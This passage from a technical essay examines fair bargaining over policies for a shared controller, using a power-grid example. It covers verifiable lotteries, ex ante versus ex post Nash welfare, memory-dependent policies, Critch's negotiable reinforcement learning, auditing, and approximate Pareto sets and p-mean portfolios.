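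One remedy is to allow only policies that give every party at least its fallback. Here only $a_3$ qualifies, so there is no lottery and the outcome is (0.5, 0.5). The south gets about 0.04 less than under the Nash lottery, but neither region wants to leave the agreement. The parties could instead penalize withdrawal, or delay the draw until it is too late to withdraw. That may keep the north in the agreement, but it doesn't make losing more acceptable to the people without power.

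In davidad's draft, the parties decide whether to deploy a policy only after the solver has selected it. If the draw is over by then, the parties that lost can vote against the result and may have enough votes to block it. The parties can avoid this by voting on the lottery before the draw and agreeing that the result will be final.

### Letting everyone check the draw

Losers may also suspect that someone rigged the draw. For a verifiable source of randomness, davidad suggested something like drand, a *public randomness beacon* that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. Before the draw, the parties publish a digital fingerprint and probability for each policy, a rule for turning the beacon's number into a choice, and the future round of the beacon they will use. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, they could divide the number by 29 and take the remainder. A remainder from 0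 to 23 selects $a_3$, and one from 24 to 28 selects $a_2$. Once the number is out, anyone can repeat the division and check that the deployed policy's fingerprint matches the one published for the selected policy.

This works only if nobody could have predicted or chosen the number. Several independent organisations run drand. Their computers jointly produce a digital signature for each round, and the random number is computed from it. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can't try several and keep the one they prefer. Anyone can check the signature with the network's public key. Operators could learn the number early only if enough of them colluded to produce the signature ahead of time.

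The parties still have to prevent some simpler forms of cheating. If the list of policies isn't fixed before the number appears, someone could reorder it to change which policy is chosen. A party that can demand a new draw by claiming a technical fault has an incentive to do so whenever it loses. The agreement should therefore define in advance what counts as a fault and name a backup round.

A single draw is also the easiest kind of randomness to check. A controller that randomises every evening needs a new random number each time, and inspectors must compare its actions with the published numbers for as long as it runs. A timetable needs no random numbers, but inspectors still have to check that the controller follows it.

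## When must a fair policy remember the past?

Suppose a storm damages the grid for two nights and leaves enough power for only one region each night. On the first night, the line that broke determines which region has power, and each region has a probability of one half. On the second night, the controller chooses the region. By then the grid is in the same state whichever region had power the night before. A night of power is worth 1 to either region, and neither gets any power without a deal.

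A controller with a record of the first night can give the second night to the other region. Each region then gets exactly 1, so the product of their gains is always 1. A memoryless controller can't do this, because the current state doesn't show who had power. If it tosses a fair coin, each region's expected gain is still 1, but half the time one region gets both nights and the product is zero, so the expected product is ½. Changing the odds doesn't help, because if the controller picks the north with probability $q$, each region gets one night with probability $\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q = \tfrac12$.

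The Nash program over occupancy measures gives both controllers the same score because it uses only expected values, which a memoryless policy can always match. Memory matters once the parties care about the payoffs they actually receive.

The gap between policies with and without memory grows with the number of parties. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022), one of $n$ parties, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the policy then gives a unit to everyone except one party of its choice. A policy with memory leaves out the party that already has a unit, so everyone ends up with one unit and welfare, measured as the geometric mean of the totals, is always 1. Without memory, the policy leaves out the right party with probability $1/n$, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing and welfare is 0. Its expected welfare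 is therefore $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten parties.

### Welfare of the average, or average welfare

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has its own names for ex ante and ex post welfare. A *return* is the total utility from one run, and to *scalarise* a list of returns is to turn it into a single number with a welfare function $W$. If $R$ is the list of the parties' returns, ex ante welfare is the *scalarised expected return* (SER) and ex post welfare is the *expected scalarised return* (ESR):

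$$\text{SER} = W(\mathbb{E}[R]), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[W(R)].$$

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates when SER and ESR are each suitable. SER fits a company that edits large numbers of videos every day, because it cares about average power use and delay. ESR fits a patient who will have a treatment only once, because the patient cares about that one result. Either could suit a grid controller. A region's good and bad winters may balance out over thirty years, but that does little for people who lose power this winter.

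The ex ante and ex post Nash products can favour different policies even when no memory is needed. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two lopsided actions and one balanced action. A coin toss between the lopsided actions has an ex ante Nash product of 25, but the product in each run is 9. The balanced action scores 16 on both measures, so it is the best choice ex post, while the coin toss is best ex ante.

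A policy that is best ex post may not be on the Pareto frontier of expected values. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi with time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each, for returns of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A lottery that picks A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise gives each neighbourhood an expected 1.2 rides, which beats (1, 1) for both. But in every run, one neighbourhood gets no rides. Parties who judge by actual outcomes would choose (1, 1), which they would not find on a map of the frontier.

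They also have to choose the exact form of the Nash formula. Ex ante, the product of gains, its geometric mean and its logarithm all have the same maximum, so the choice makes no difference. Ex post, it can. Suppose one controller gives two regions gains of (2, 2) every winter, and another gives them (1, 1) or (3, 3) with equal probability:

| Ex post measure | Always (2, 2) | (1, 1) or (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
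| Average product | 4 | 5 |
| Average geometric mean | 2 | 2 |
| Average sum of logarithms | about 1.39 | about 1.10 |

The gamble scores higher under the product, the steady controller scores higher under the logarithm, and the two tie under the geometric mean. An agreement to "maximise realised Nash welfare" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which measure to use. The product is also unreliable when gains are negative. If a bad winter leaves both regions one unit below their fallbacks, the product is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$, the same as if both had gained a unit. Fan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by considering only policies whose totals are never negative.

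### Adding the past to the state

Value iteration, like other dynamic programming methods, picks the best way to continue from each state regardless of how the system got there. This works when the objective is a sum, because the utility already received is a fixed amount that doesn't affect which continuation is best.

When a policy maximizes the product of the parties' total rewards, the best choice in a state can depend on what they have already received. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one continuation is worth (1, 1) and another is worth (10, 0). With no earlier rewards, the first is better because its product is 1 rather than 0. But if the parties have already received (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) or (10, 10), whose products are 11 and 100, so the second is better.

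The remedy is to treat the past as part of the state. Peng and colleagues prove that the controller doesn't need the whole history, only the current state $s$, the list $R$ of what each party has received so far and the number of steps left, $t$. When no steps are left, the value is $V(s,R,0) = W(R)$. Before that, leaving out the discount,

$$V(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, R+\rho(s,a),\, t-1\big),$$

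where $\rho(s,a)$ is the list of the parties' immediate utilities. In the storm example, if the north had power on the first night, then $R = (1,0)$ on the second. Giving the north another night leads to $W(2,0) = 0$, and giving it to the south leads to $W(1,1) = 1$. The controller also needs to know the time left because, for instance, the taxi shouldn't drive to B if it won't have time to serve a passenger there.

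Kim and colleagues give each action a reward equal to the change it makes in the welfare of the totals so far, $W(R+\rho(s,a)) - W(R)$. Over a run, these rewards sum to the welfare of the final totals, up to a constant. The enlarged problem is then an ordinary MDP with one objective, so existing software can solve it and some optimal policy never randomises. Parties who judge by realised totals therefore don't need a lottery, unless they add guarantees about expected values.

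Hall and colleagues see this kind of correction as an advantage of control systems. Because a controller keeps measuring what happens, it can compensate people for events that nobody chose, which a one-off allocation can't do.

### How much memory costs

Suppose each party receives 0 or 1 on each of 20 evenings. A party's total can take 21 values, so $n$ parties can have up to $21^n$ combinations of totals. That is 441 for two parties and about 4 million for five. The model with a hundred states would grow to 44,100 states for two parties and about 408 million for five, even without tracking how many evenings are left.

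The structure of the problem can greatly reduce the number of combinations of totals. If exactly one of five regions gets power each evening, the regions' totals after 20 evenings must add up to 20, which leaves 10,626 combinations. Discounting increases the number of possible totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit has a different value each evening, and all $2^{20}$ patterns of zeros and ones give different totals, so a single party has more than a million possible totals. Kim and colleagues point out that when rewards can be any real number, so can the totals, and a program can't list them.

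Peng and colleagues deal with this by rounding each party's total down to a multiple of a small number $\alpha$. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, then applies the recursion to the rounded totals. They prove that it finds an approximately optimal policy in *pseudopolynomial* time, meaning time polynomial in the numerical values of inputs such as the number of steps. By comparison, a program that recorded every history separately could have to store $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ sequences of states in the hundred-state model.

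The guarantee requires a fixed number of parties and a smooth welfare function, meaning that a small change in the totals makes only a small change in welfare. The geometric mean qualifies when the number of steps is limited, but its logarithm doesn't, because it falls without limit as any party's total approaches zero. The number of parties also has to be small in practice. Rounding to multiples of 0.01 on each of 20 evenings loses at most 0.2 from a party's total, but leaves 2,001 possible totals for each party. That makes about 4 million combinations of totals for two parties and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for five.

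If welfare never falls when a total rises, rounding can also bound how far a policy's welfare is from the optimum. A program that always rounds down computes a value no higher than the true welfare of the policy it returns, and a second program that always rounds up computes a value no lower than the true optimum. The parties can reduce $\alpha$ until the gap between the two values is small enough for them.

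Fan and colleagues prove that maximising realised Nash welfare is *APX-hard* when the number of parties is unlimited, so no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. Their proof turns each indivisible good, such as a mobile generator, into a state where each action gives the good to one party. A policy is then an allocation of the goods, so the hardness of dividing them carries over, even though nothing in the model is random. This doesn't conflict with the approximation algorithm, because the hardness proof lets the number of parties grow.

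### Experiments with memory

Fan and colleagues also built a learning algorithm, *Welfare Q-Learning*. For each state and action, it estimates what every party will receive afterwards. It adds these estimates to what each party has received so far, then picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

The algorithm can choose badly because its estimates ignore what the parties have already received. Suppose they have received (0, 10), and one action leads to the choice above between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The algorithm values that choice at (1, 1), the better option when the past is ignored, and so predicts a final product of 11. If another action is worth (3, 0), for a final product of 30, the algorithm chooses it and misses the total of (10, 10) that the first action could have led to.

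It still did well in their experiments, in which they ran each method 50 times. In a simulated taxi service with one objective per route, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights, since any fixed weights neglected some routes. It also beat a memoryless policy that used the same estimates. The closest competitor served one route for 227 steps, then switched to the next. That schedule worked less well in a second simulation, where the controller collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random, because the controller passed by nearby items that weren't next on the schedule. The algorithm learned more slowly when there were more objectives. In later experiments, Peng and colleagues also found that the alternatives could do much worse than their approximation algorithm.

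Kim and colleagues' 2026 method, AETDICE, can be set anywhere between ex ante and ex post fairness. It applies a welfare function to each run's totals, averages the results over runs, and applies a second welfare function to the averages. A parameter $\alpha$ shifts the emphasis from individual runs at 0 to averages at 1. In their taxi simulation with two groups of passengers, the ex post policy served both groups in each of 100 runs. The ex ante policy served only one group in each run and was fair only on average. In one run, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the ex post policy switched to the second group, while the ex ante policy stayed with the first. An intermediate policy, with $\alpha = 0.45$, chose between the two at random.

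In another of their simulations, the ex ante policy's returns were higher on average but varied much more between runs. The ex ante policy also takes less computation. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) needs only one extra number per party to optimise ex ante welfare, and its policy depends only on the current state.

### Several timescales at once

Parties may care about single evenings, whole winters and long-run averages at the same time. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods make designers pick one of these timescales. Their example is a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small daily dose over years are all harmful.

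The figures in the example show how these aims can conflict. The worst task exposes the most skilled worker to an average dose of 17.5 a day, the next worker to 28 and the least skilled to 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 a day and around 400 a month. If only daily doses mattered, the most skilled worker should always do the worst task. But after 30 days that worker's total would be 525. To keep it below 400, someone else has to take over for at least nine days and accept a daily dose above 25.

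The same conflict can arise on a power grid, where sharing outages equally over a winter may require cutting off one region for a dangerously long time on a single night. The state must include each total that matters, with its own rule for when it resets to zero. Mertens and colleagues consider the lack of methods that optimise several timescales together a significant gap in the literature.

### When the parties disagree about the future

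Memory can also be necessary for a reason that has nothing to do with realised fairness. So far, the parties have all used the same world model. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different beliefs who each use their own probabilities to judge a policy. He proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if, for some pair of non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, every action maximises

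$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[u_1 \mid o,a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[u_2 \mid o,a].$$

Here $P_i(o \mid a)$ is the probability party $i$ assigned to the observations so far, given the actions taken, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is party $i$'s expectation of its own utility. A party therefore gains influence when its predictions come true.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss before the start, with odds set by the two weights. If the coin lands heads, the world works as the first party believes and the controller should serve that party. If it lands tails, the same holds for the second party. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is optimal in this imaginary world. As observations arrive, the controller uses Bayes' rule to update the odds on how the coin landed, and the updated odds become the new weights.

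In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, which amounts to a bet on the colour, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. With fixed weights, at least one of them would expect 20 or less.

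The weights can shift slowly when beliefs are close. Suppose the north thinks each evening has a 60% chance of high winds, and the south says 50%. If 12 of the next 20 evenings are windy, the north's weight grows by a factor of only about 1.5 relative to the south's. If all 20 are windy, the factor is about 38. With two parties, if everyone can see the state of the grid, the controller needs to store only the ratio of their weights instead of everything they have received.

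This works against ex post fairness. After the robot looks at the cake, one person has 30 and the other has nothing, so the realised product is always zero, whereas sharing would give 400. Both expected 27 only because at least one of them was wrong about the sensors. A policy that aims at realised fairness helps parties that have done badly. Critch's policy instead favours parties that guessed well, whatever they need now. Parties who want to protect everyone from a bad winter therefore have a reason to refuse such bets, even though each expects to win.

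If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. Every proof in a guaranteed safe system uses one world model, but the parties can agree to use that model without believing it. If the north thinks the model understates the risk of ice, it will still want a clause that gives it priority when the lines freeze. Critch also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has no wish to revise its own view in response. He leaves open how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs to get a better deal.

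Unequal patience has a similar effect, as the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) indicates. If the north discounts by 0.9 per evening and the south by 0.99, the south's relative weight in a fixed sum of their utilities grows by 10% each evening, reaching about 2.6 times its initial value after ten. The controller then needs to track how many evenings have passed, but not who received what.

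### Can anyone audit a policy with a memory?

In principle, a policy with memory can still be formally verified. A model checker can treat the totals as part of the state, as it does with the automata for temporal-logic requests, and check the enlarged model in the usual way. The main difficulty is the model's size, which is manageable for two regions with 441 combinations of totals but may not be for five regions.

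Checking individual decisions is harder. An inspector who sees only that the south lost power tonight can't tell whether the controller followed the agreement. The inspector also needs the earlier totals and has to trust the meters and software that produced them. A mistake in November can affect decisions until March. The regions also have a motive to dispute the records, since a region that appears to have received less will get more. Under Critch's rule, the inspector needs the parties' original forecasts too.

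A policy with memory can be easier to audit than one that randomises. A controller that doesn't randomise always takes the same action given the same state and totals, so anyone with the records can repeat the calculation. People can also recognise the reason for a decision, such as that the south had power last night and the north didn't.

A policy's memory is easy to publish and check if it is a short list of totals, but not if a neural network compresses the whole history into thousands of numbers. The agreement should therefore state which totals the controller keeps, who measures them and when they reset to zero. The reset date can be contentious, because if the totals restart every October, a region that had a bad winter loses its claim to compensation just before the next winter.

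## How many policies does it take to represent the frontier?

Parties who haven't agreed on a bargaining rule may want to compare the main options first. A frontier can have infinitely many points, and even its corners may be too numerous to list. The parties could instead compare a short list of policies that is guaranteed to include, for any policy someone later proposes, one that is nearly as good for every party.

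Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, studied lists of this kind. A set of policies is an *ε-approximate Pareto set* if, for every policy $\sigma$, it contains a policy $\sigma'$ with

$$u_i(\sigma) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,u_i(\sigma') \quad\text{for every party } i.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no party could gain more than 10% by switching from $\sigma'$ to $\sigma$.

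### Dividing the values into cells

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a fairly small set always exists by dividing the space of values into cells whose sides grow by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose every party's value is between 0.01 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The cell boundaries for each party are then at 0.01, 0.011, 0.0121 and so on, each 10% above the last. Since $1.1^{49}$ is just over 100, 49 steps cover the range.

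With two parties, the marks on the north's axis divide the plane into 49 columns. In each column that contains a policy, we keep the one that is best for the south. Any other policy in the column gives the north at most 10% more than the kept policy and gives the south no more, so 49 policies are enough. With $k$ parties, cells in the values of $k-1$ parties replace the columns, and the bound is $49^{k-1}$.

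| Parties | Policies at 10% tolerance | Policies at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 463 |
| 3 | 2,401 | about 214,000 |
| 5 | about 5.8 million | about $4.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 10 | about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ | about $10^{24}$ |

These are upper limits, and a particular frontier may need far fewer policies. But the limit is polynomial only if the number of parties is fixed, because each new party multiplies it by 49.

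The parties also have to find the policies, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis reduce to the *gap problem*. Given a list of minimum values $b$, a program must either return a policy that gives every party $i$ at least $b_i$, or report that no policy gives every party at least $(1+\delta)\,b_i$. If some policy meets the first condition but none meets the second, either answer is acceptable. Solving one gap problem at each corner of a slightly finer grid, and keeping the policies returned, produces an approximate Pareto set. Conversely, anyone with such a set can solve the gap problem by searching it. So for a fixed number of parties, there is an efficient algorithm for finding an approximate Pareto set exactly when there is one for the gap problem.

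The slack can make a hard problem easy, as it did for policies without randomness in the earlier broken-lines example. If policies may randomise, a linear program answers each query exactly. With two parties, one linear program per column is then enough. It maximises the south's value while giving the north at least the column's lower mark. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the frontier of a discounted MDP.

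### Finding the shortest list

The grid can be wasteful. In the storm example, suppose again that each region must get at least 0.3, so the frontier runs from (0.54, 0.3) through the corner at (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.62). At 10% tolerance the grid has seven columns, but two policies are enough. One is $a_3$, which is worth (0.5, 0.5). The other picks $a_3$ with probability 0.76 and $a_2$ otherwise, which is worth (0.38, 0.572). A single policy is not enough, because it would have to give the north about 0.49 and the south about 0.56, which is beyond the frontier.

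People have to study each policy on the list, so its length matters even when computing time is plentiful. With two parties and exact answers from the solver, a simple method finds the shortest list. It starts at one end of the frontier, takes the furthest policy that is still good enough for that end, and repeats from the first point not yet covered.

If the solver's answers have some error, a program may miss a policy that could replace several others. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2008) constructs two cases that a program with approximate answers can't tell apart in polynomial time. A single solution represents all the others in the first case, but that solution doesn't exist in the second, where any list needs two. A program that must be right in both cases therefore has to return two solutions, which is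 twice the minimum for the first. The paper also gives an algorithm that never returns more than twice the minimum, provided it can approximately optimise one objective under a strict limit on the other. If it can only solve gap problems, the best general factor is three.

*One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) notes that with three parties, finding the shortest list is NP-hard even when every available solution is written out. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis report that no algorithm restricted to gap problems can guarantee a list within a constant factor of the shortest length at the original tolerance. But a program that relaxes the tolerance from 10% to slightly over 21% can find a list at most four times as long as the shortest one for 10%.

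The parties might instead fix the length of the list, perhaps because they have time to discuss only five policies, and look for the smallest possible tolerance. With two parties, finding it is NP-hard in general, but algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best tolerance factor, $1+\varepsilon$. With three parties, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within any constant multiple of the best factor unless P = NP.

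### What lotteries save

At a tolerance of 1%, the shortest list for the storm frontier grows from two policies to 22. Yet the frontier consists of only two straight edges, and lotteries can reach every point on them. In *Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, Diakonikolas (2011) uses a straight frontier to show why listing the points between its ends is redundant. An *ε-convex Pareto set* avoids this redundancy by letting a lottery over listed policies stand in for a proposal. Three policies, one at each end and one at the corner, then represent the storm frontier exactly. Such sets can be arbitrarily smaller than ordinary ones, but the parties must be willing to accept the lotteries.

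Convexity also makes the computation easier, because weighted solves are enough. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2013), in *How good is the Chord algorithm?*, report that for two parties with exact weighted solves and a convex achievable set, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest set of policies that approximates the frontier. If the solves are only approximate, *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves* (2008) gives a list at most three times as long as necessary, or six times if the available outcomes are separate points. The algorithm in *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) works for more than two objectives, and its error factor is $1+\varepsilon$ times that of its weighted solver.

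Daskalakis and colleagues distinguish the number of policies people must examine from the number of weighted solves the computer must perform. A doctor choosing a radiotherapy plan may have time to study only a few, while the computer can run many more solves. Their paper counts the solves used by the *Chord algorithm*, which picks its weights as Forejt and colleagues' method does with two parties. If values range from $2^{-m}$ to $2^m$, the ratio of the algorithm's solves to the minimum may grow almost in proportion to $m$. On frontiers generated at random from roughly uniform distributions, the ratio grows only like $\log m$. No algorithm can keep this ratio below a constant in every case, because the algorithm has to discover the frontier's shape as it runs.

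A convex achievable set can also shorten ordinary lists, even if the final choice must be a listed policy. The grid needs more cells when some values are tiny. If a party's value could be as low as one in a million, each party would need 145 steps instead of 49. In *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on list length for convex sets that don't depend on this range. At 10% tolerance with ten parties, one of their bounds is below $10^{14}$. For two parties the same formula gives more than 14,000, so the grid's 49 is much smaller.

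The first step in the proof is also useful for bargaining. If one of $k$ parties is picked at random, with equal probabilities, and its favourite policy is used, each party expects at least $1/k$ of its best possible value, as long as values can't be negative. In the original storm example, this is the fair coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which gives each region exactly half its best. So a single lottery always represents the whole frontier, but with ten parties it guarantees each only a tenth of its best possible value.

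Compton and colleagues also show that a good guarantee can require exponentially many policies. Suppose twenty regions form ten pairs, and each pair shares one generator, whose time can be split between the two regions in any proportion. For every way of choosing one region from each pair, the list must contain a policy that gives each chosen region at least $1/1.9$ of its best. Each chosen region then needs its generator about 53% of the time. Only one region in a pair can have more than half, so each choice needs its own policy, and the list needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies even with a tolerance of 90%.

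### When nearly every policy is efficient

With two parties, discarding inefficient policies removes most of a random list. With ten, it may remove very little. Suppose each party is equally likely to prefer either of two policies, independently of the others. All $n$ parties prefer the first with probability $2^{-n}$, and the same goes for the second, so the chance that either policy is better for everyone is

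$$2 \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}.$$

This is one half for two parties and 1 in 512 for ten.

A policy is on the frontier only if no other policy on the list dominates it. If a list contains 1,000 policies with independent random values for each party, an average of between seven and eight are undominated with two parties, and about 765 with ten. Dominance therefore rules out fewer policies as parties are added, and *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes the same effect in simulations.

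*Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) reports that in NK-landscapes, artificial optimisation problems with adjustable difficulty, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty. When nearly every solution is Pareto-optimal, search programs that keep whatever is undominated have almost nothing to guide them. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) suggests that, in the extreme, they amount to picking at random from the policies found so far.

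Preferences in a real grid won't be independent and random, so these figures can't predict how many efficient controllers it has. They do show why "this policy is Pareto-optimal" becomes a weaker recommendation as more parties join, and why the choice of policy then depends more on the bargaining rule.

### One party can decide the outcome

The bargaining rules also have problems with many parties. Suppose an island joins the talks after a storm has destroyed its only cable, and no policy can restore its power this winter. Its gain is zero under every policy, so every policy has a Nash product of zero and the formula ranks them all equally. The logarithmic version has no feasible point.

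The parties can detect this before solving for the Nash outcome, because the linear programs that find each party's largest possible gain for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution will return zero for the island. The others can then leave the island out of the product but constrain its outcome to be no worse than its fallback. An equal lottery over the remaining parties' best policies gives each of them a positive gain, so the Nash product can be used again. If lotteries aren't allowed, there may be no policy that benefits all of them.

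But leaving the island out creates a sharp boundary. Suppose engineers find a repair that could work with probability up to 0.001. The island now has full influence, because the Nash formula depends only on proportional changes. Raising the island's chance from 0.0004 to 0.001 would increase the Nash product by a quarter even if it halved another region's gain. An agreement that drops parties with no prospects should therefore include a rule for parties with almost none.

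The egalitarian solution can depend even more heavily on one party. Suppose one policy gives nine regions gains of 0.9 and the island 0.05, while another gives the nine regions 0.5 and the island 0.051. The egalitarian rule selects the second, which lowers each of the nine regions' gains by 0.4 to raise the island's by 0.001. The Nash product is nearly 200 times as large under the first policy. If these are the only two policies, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects the first, because it gives the island about 98% of the most it could get.

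Such cases are more likely in larger groups. If each party independently had a 5% chance of being in the island's position, a group of fifty would have a 92% chance of including at least one such party. Parties who want to give priority to the worst off may still accept the result, but they should know how much of it depends on one party's data.

### Merging and dropping parties

Real interests may be correlated, which would make it more likely that one of two policies is better for everyone. If ten regions formed two blocs whose members always agreed, one of two random policies would be better for every region half the time, as with two parties. However, parties bargain most over what they disagree about. When regions divide a fixed amount of power, more for one means less for another, so every division that uses all the power is Pareto-optimal, even with only two regions.

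Designers can also merge parties on purpose. Putting ten regions into three groups cuts the bound at 10% tolerance from $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ policies to 2,401. But if each group is represented by its average gain, a policy can score well while leaving one region with nothing. Gains of (0.9, 0.9, 0) average 0.6, which is higher than the average for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Using the smallest gain in each group avoids this and still fits into a linear program, but it gives the worst-off member the same power over its group that the island had over everyone.

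Another option is to drop objectives that add no information. Suppose the east's utility is always the average of the north's and the south's. If a policy is at least as good as another for the north and south, it is also at least as good for the east, so removing the east doesn't change which policies are Pareto-optimal. The same holds whenever one party's utility is a weighted sum of the others' with non-negative weights, plus any constant. A linear program can find such weights, if they exist, from the parties' utilities for each state and action.

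If the match is only approximate, the error can build up. Suppose the weighted sum is within 0.01 of the east's utility every evening. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total can be off by as much as 0.1. A change of policy that harms neither the north nor the south could lower the east's total by as much as 0.2, because the error can go in opposite directions under the two policies. The parties should therefore recompute the dropped party's value under every policy on the final list.

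Even an exactly redundant party can change the bargain. Suppose two regions, north and south, divide one unit of power, and neither gets any without a deal. The Nash solution gives each region half. If the north sends two delegations with identical utilities, the second doesn't change which policies are on the frontier, but the solution now maximises $u_1^2\,u_2$, where $u_1$ is the north's utility and $u_2$ the south's, and gives the north two thirds. So parties can drop redundant objectives when they compute the frontier, but they need to settle who counts as a separate party, and with what weight, before they apply the bargaining rule.

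### A few policies for a family of rules

The parties may be willing to leave most of the frontier unexplored if they agree on the kind of rule they want. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of welfare functions called *generalised $p$-means*:

$$f(u,p) = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$, welfare is the parties' average utility. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the Nash formula with fallbacks of zero, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it becomes the smallest utility. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to the worst off. An *α-approximate portfolio* is a set of policies that contains, for every $p$ from $-\infty$ to 1, a policy with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest possible welfare.

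The size of such a portfolio doesn't have to grow with the number of parties. For any policy, the $p$-mean never falls as $p$ rises. Start with a policy that is best at some $p$, and raise $p$ until the best achievable welfare has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The policy's own welfare hasn't fallen, so it is still good enough for every $p$ in between. Then add the best policy at the new $p$ and repeat. If each party's reward at each step is between $L$ and $U$, and $\kappa = U/L$, the best welfare can grow by at most a factor of $\kappa$ in total. So about

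$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

policies are enough. Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their algorithm, up to a constant factor. With rewards from 0.01 to 1 and $\alpha = 1/1.1$, the formula gives 49, the same as the grid for two parties, but now for ten parties or a hundred.

The algorithm has to start above $-\infty$, so with $k$ parties it begins at $p_0 = -\ln k / \ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about −22 for ten parties and $\alpha = 0.9$. At $p_0$, the $p$-mean is so close to the smallest utility that one policy works there and for every lower $p$. The result holds both for welfare of expected totals and for expected welfare of realised totals, but the solver must be able to optimise whichever measure the parties choose.

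Kim, Moondra and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems. The first was a simulated taxi service with four routes. The second was allocating aid after a natural disaster to twelve clusters of neighbourhoods, which differed in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The third used a model of a health programme run by ARMMAN, a charity in India that sends automated voice messages to mothers and has enough staff to telephone only some of them. The objectives in this third problem favoured different social groups. The table compares each portfolio's lowest welfare ratio over the tested values of $p$ with the ratios for the same number of policies chosen at random and for the best policies at random values of $p$.

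| Problem | Policies | Portfolio | Random policies | Random values of $p$ | Solves for the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.890 | 9 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 0.888 | 43 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.545 | 0.941 | 7 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.953 | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 144 |

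So a handful of well-chosen policies covered the family, but finding them took many more solves than there were policies. Another heuristic uses only one solve per policy and always explores the interval of $p$ that looks worst covered. It reached 0.990 on the health problem with seven solves. On the disaster problem, it reached 0.921 after two solves and didn't improve with three more.

The ratios are limited evidence because, in all three experiments, the solver chose from a finite set of policies that had already been trained. A ratio of 1.000 therefore means only that no policy in that set did better. Training also introduces errors. One taxi portfolio of eight policies was meant to reach 0.9 but reached 0.87, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues attribute to randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

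The bound also requires every reward to be positive. If a party gets nothing, $\kappa$ is infinite, so the island would break this method too. The formula uses total utilities, so parties with non-zero fallbacks would have to use their gains over those fallbacks instead, and these gains can be arbitrarily close to zero.

A portfolio may also leave out outcomes that matter to the parties. In the storm example with a minimum of 0.3 for each region, $a_3$ alone is optimal for every $p$ in the family. It gives the regions equal values, so its $p$-mean is always 0.5, and no policy has an average above 0.5. A portfolio therefore needs just one policy, compared with 22 for a list that represents the frontier to within 1%. But this portfolio leaves out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, about (0.46, 0.53), which the south prefers to $a_3$. To see that solution, the south would have to ask for a portfolio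 based on each region's fraction of its largest possible gain.

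## What can reinforcement learning do when the model is too large to solve?

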